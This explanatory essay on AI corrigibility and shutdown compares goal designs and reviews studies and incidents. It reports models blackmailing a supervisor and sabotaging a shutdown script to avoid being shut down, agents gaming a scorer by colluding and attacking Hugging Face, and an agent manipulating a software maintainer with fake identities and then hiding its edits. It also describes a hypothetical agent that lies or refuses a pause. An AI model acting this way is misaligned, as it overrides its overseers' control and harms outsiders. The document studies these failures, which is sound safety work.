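The designs so far try to make the agent indifferent to some effect it has on people. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham instead let the agent pursue its goal through living people, but make people's power that goal. If changing the lock takes away the owner's ability to close her workshop, the agent has a reason not to change it.

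*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sets out how to calculate such a goal. The robot gets no reward for tasks. It uses a model of how people behave when they pursue different goals to estimate how capable each person is of achieving each goal she might have. It combines these estimates into a measure of that person's power, and combines the measures for everyone at a given moment. It then combines the results over all later moments and all possible futures. The robot tends to choose actions that lead to higher totals.

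This agent values its owner's ability to get whatever she turns out to want, so it needn't find out what that is. Heitzig and Potham conclude from simple worked examples and a grid-world experiment that such an agent would accept correction. They also expect it to hesitate before irreversible actions and to ask for confirmation a suitable number of times. They think it might be a safer and still very beneficial alternative to reward-maximising agents.

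Heitzig and Potham also list less welcome behaviour, though they say it isn't clear whether it should count as undesirable. The agent might manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it, and shift power from one person to another. It would do these things only when they increased aggregate human power. In the workshop, the agent might tell the owner that a dangerous saw is broken, because losing a finger would limit what she can do. If she objects to being lied to, that reason probably won't change her mind. If the agent also kept the lights on for the whole street, it might not let her switch it off.

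This approach depends on the robot's model of people. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could make the model convenient but inaccurate, leading to a kind of wishful thinking about how people behave. A robot that overestimates how well people cope without help could leave them helpless while believing they were still powerful. They say the approach still needs testing in large, safety-critical settings with real people.

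### What else passes through people

Designing an agent to plan as if it cannot influence a sealed letter does almost no harm to its planning, because the letter's contents really will stay the same whatever the agent does. But people do respond to what the agent does. If it plans as if they didn't, it will wrongly predict how they will respond to honest dealings as well as to manipulation.

The earlier case of the owner who means to lock up at five illustrates this. The agent can ask her for another hour or change the lock. The table compares each plan's true value with its score when the designer fixes the owner's behaviour at what it would be if the agent did nothing. That fixed behaviour includes whether she succeeds in locking up.

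| What the agent does | True expected utility | Score with her behaviour fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Asks for another hour | 8.2 | 4 |
| Changes the lock | 9.7 | 4 |

The agent no longer has a reason to change the lock, but it also has no reason to ask her. It won't phone the timber merchant, whose delivery depends on the call, and it won't warn a customer that a chair has a loose leg unless the warning itself earns points.

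Making the polite request the default doesn't help. The agent then scores every plan as if she had responded to being asked, so saying nothing also scores 8.2. If asking takes any effort, the agent keeps quiet, counts on the extra hour and gets locked out at five.

The designer could do less damage by closing only the path through what the owner believes because the agent deceived her, and leaving open the path through what the owner believes for good reasons. The diagram would then need separate variables for the two kinds of belief, and the designer would need a way to tell which of them a given remark affects. For example, "The glue is still wet" may be true, but the agent may have picked it from twenty true remarks because it would keep the owner from looking at the clock. To draw the diagram, the designer has to decide whether saying it is manipulation, but she turned to path-specific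 objectives because she couldn't write that judgement into the goal.

Shutdown is easier to separate from other human actions. A shutdown button sends a definite signal, and a carpenter's machine can do most of its work while being indifferent to whether someone presses it. That may be why the most precise proposals concern buttons. The owner's goodwill, suspicions and supply of wood have no such signal, and the machine needs to respond to all of them to be useful to her.

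## How current AI models treat people who stand in the way

No AI model now in use has an uninfluenceable goal. A language model acts on the habits its developers trained into it and on the instructions it is given, and people can change both. Tests on such models therefore can't show what fixing a goal would achieve. They can show whether an AI system will act against people who are in the way of its task but have no say in what the task is, which is one part of the argument about obstacles and resources.

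### Blackmail before a shutdown

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a study of what it calls *agentic misalignment*. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), leading models put under pressure in simulated companies chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or keep themselves running. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the best-known case. Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

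A model in this position might resist because the company is about to abandon the goal it gave the model, or because the model objects to being replaced even by a successor that would do the same work. The workshop agent has only the first reason, since it accepts being replaced by a machine that will probably make more chairs.

To try to separate the two, Anthropic ran a version in which the models had no explicit goal and the emails said that the replacement had the same priorities and performed better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote in their reasoning that nobody could verify the claim about the new system, or that an executive who was having an affair couldn't be trusted. That resembles the workshop agent's doubt that the new machine points to the same letter. Others wrote that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad, or that self-preservation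 was critical. The researchers suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

The study shows models acting against a person who stood in their way. It is weaker evidence that they do so as a means to a goal, because in this version they had no assigned goal for the blackmail to serve.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

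Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, ran a simpler test. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

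An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the researchers made clear that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. This fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Another possible explanation for these results is that the instructions were ambiguous. The user had asked for answers and announced a shutdown that would prevent them, without saying which mattered more. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this explanation in a similar environment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and two OpenAI models. When the team told the models that shutdown came first and explained exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It didn't return when the team added that the model would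 be wiped and replaced by a better one. All three models also complied every time under the original, unclear instructions when the shutdown was moved to after they had submitted their answers.

That last variation works much like the test for intention that Ward and colleagues proposed. Once the models had submitted their answers, resisting shutdown could no longer help with the maths, and they stopped resisting. They had apparently resisted to finish the task rather than to survive. Some may not have thought they were resisting anyone. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply under the original setup, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

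This result is good evidence against a general drive to survive, at least in this environment. It is much weaker evidence against the argument about obstacles, which assumes only that the model has a task shutdown would interrupt. Telling a model that shutdown outranks the maths problems gives people's control more weight in what the model is trying to do, which makes the argument's last premise false.

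The remedy works because these models treat new instructions as part of their task. An agent whose goal is in a sealed letter would not, so the letter's author would have to include that priority before sealing it. Fixing the goal therefore takes away the simplest remedy researchers have found for resistance to shutdown.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to draw strong conclusions from Palisade's results. The models had no opportunity to cause serious harm, and this was one study of one task. Most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified came from Grok 4, which researchers already considered unusually risky, and the DeepMind team eliminated resistance in its own tests by clarifying the instructions further. Thorstad is disputing the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would accept shutdown when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe,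 and a maths quiz provides little evidence about that. The low stakes matter less for the claim that a system may override people to finish an ordinary job, but the unclear instructions weaken the evidence for both claims.

### Lessons from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) raises broader objections to research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't share. The researchers, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, compare this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. One team was impressed when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that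 the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming often rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what counts as scheming, and describe models as if they had human intentions. They point out that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways for the model to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure, as its designers acknowledged. The scenario shows that a model can produce blackmail, but not how often one would in a less contrived situation.

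They compare the shutdown tests to a hypothetical case in which a model is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between them. This conflict has the same form as the one between finishing the maths and shutting down, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity. They also compare a model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without being likely to hurt anyone offstage.

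The comparison with desserts is a fair warning about how much a rate of resistance can show by itself. DeepMind partly answered this objection by varying the instructions and the timing of the shutdown to see which made the difference, and Anthropic's version without an assigned goal also helps to answer it. But unlike a choice of dessert, blocking a shutdown overrides somebody's decision, whatever made the model waver. The comparison with an actor also offers little reassurance if the model's actions affect people who don't know that it may be playing a part, as happened in two incidents in July 2026.

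### An attack to find out how a test was scored

That month, OpenAI ran many AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These estimates come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an investigation by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

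Many of the tasks were impossible to solve through the specified flaw. The agents soon worked out what data they needed to submit, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for obtaining the data the wrong way. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had AI agents label the reasons that 100 attackers gave in their written reasoning, and most attackers gave several.

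| Reason for joining the attack | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to choose one main reason for each attacker, it chose the scorer for about 60 attackers and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30.

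A fixed goal is meant to make fooling the scorer pointless. An agent whose goal was to break into the program in the permitted way would gain nothing by making a scorer believe it had done so. But these agents behaved as if their goal was to pass, and they thought they could influence what counted as a pass.

Hugging Face did not decide whether the agents passed. To them, the company was a possible source of information, login details and computers. This illustrates the other incentive, which remains even when an AI cannot influence its goal. An agent that honestly wanted a solution could also have had a reason to break in and look for one.

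The agents attacked an outside company because they held a false belief about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained the data, so the agents could have passed by submitting it at once. Their designers could not have predicted the attack from how the scorer actually worked.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea after a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The investigators found that agents often reasoned about how to evade automated checks but very rarely about how to evade people. They found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

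Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the results. Self-preservation is not an easy explanation for this, and neither is each agent pursuing only its own task. One researcher suggested that training to collaborate might explain it. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve one another, and did so more when they knew that other models existed. The study's researchers suggested that the models might be copying human loyalty or have a general aversion to harming other agents. If this behaviour is common, when someone switches off one agent, others may resist even if they have no stake in its task.

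METR's findings about deception are less certain than its findings about the scorer. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and describing malicious acts too charitably, so it may have missed attempts to deceive people. They also didn't check the labels in the table in detail. The labels depend on what the agents wrote while reasoning, and this may not reflect what produced their behaviour, as Summerfield and colleagues note.

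### A maintainer who refused

Later in July, agents in another test did try to manipulate people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs.

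In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It needed approval from one of the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers and pressured one of them using several fake identities it had created. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

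The maintainer had no influence over what the challenge was or whether the agent had solved it. The agent needed him only because he controlled a step on the route it had chosen. It would have needed his approval even if its instructions had come in a sealed letter. The case also fits the earlier argument about when an agent would manipulate people instead of removing them, because locking him out of the project would have prevented him from giving the approval it needed.

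AISI says nobody instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. The test's design probably contributed, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. However, agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

No one had told the agents not to contact or deceive outsiders, either. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that a clear prohibition would have been enough, although the shutdown experiments might suggest it. ExploitGym's instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw, but the agents put enormous effort into getting around that limit.

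Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The figures also can't show whether newer models are more or less likely to act against people than the models of 2025, because the shutdown experiments used a different task and counted a different kind of behaviour.

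The incident avoids one criticism that Summerfield and colleagues made of the blackmail study, since nobody designed the test to see whether a model would deceive a maintainer. The others still apply, because the number of cases is small and no control condition shows what the agents would have done with correct instructions and an explicit ban on deceiving people. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, not characters in a test. The maintainer was real either way, and AISI found that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented the agents from succeeding.
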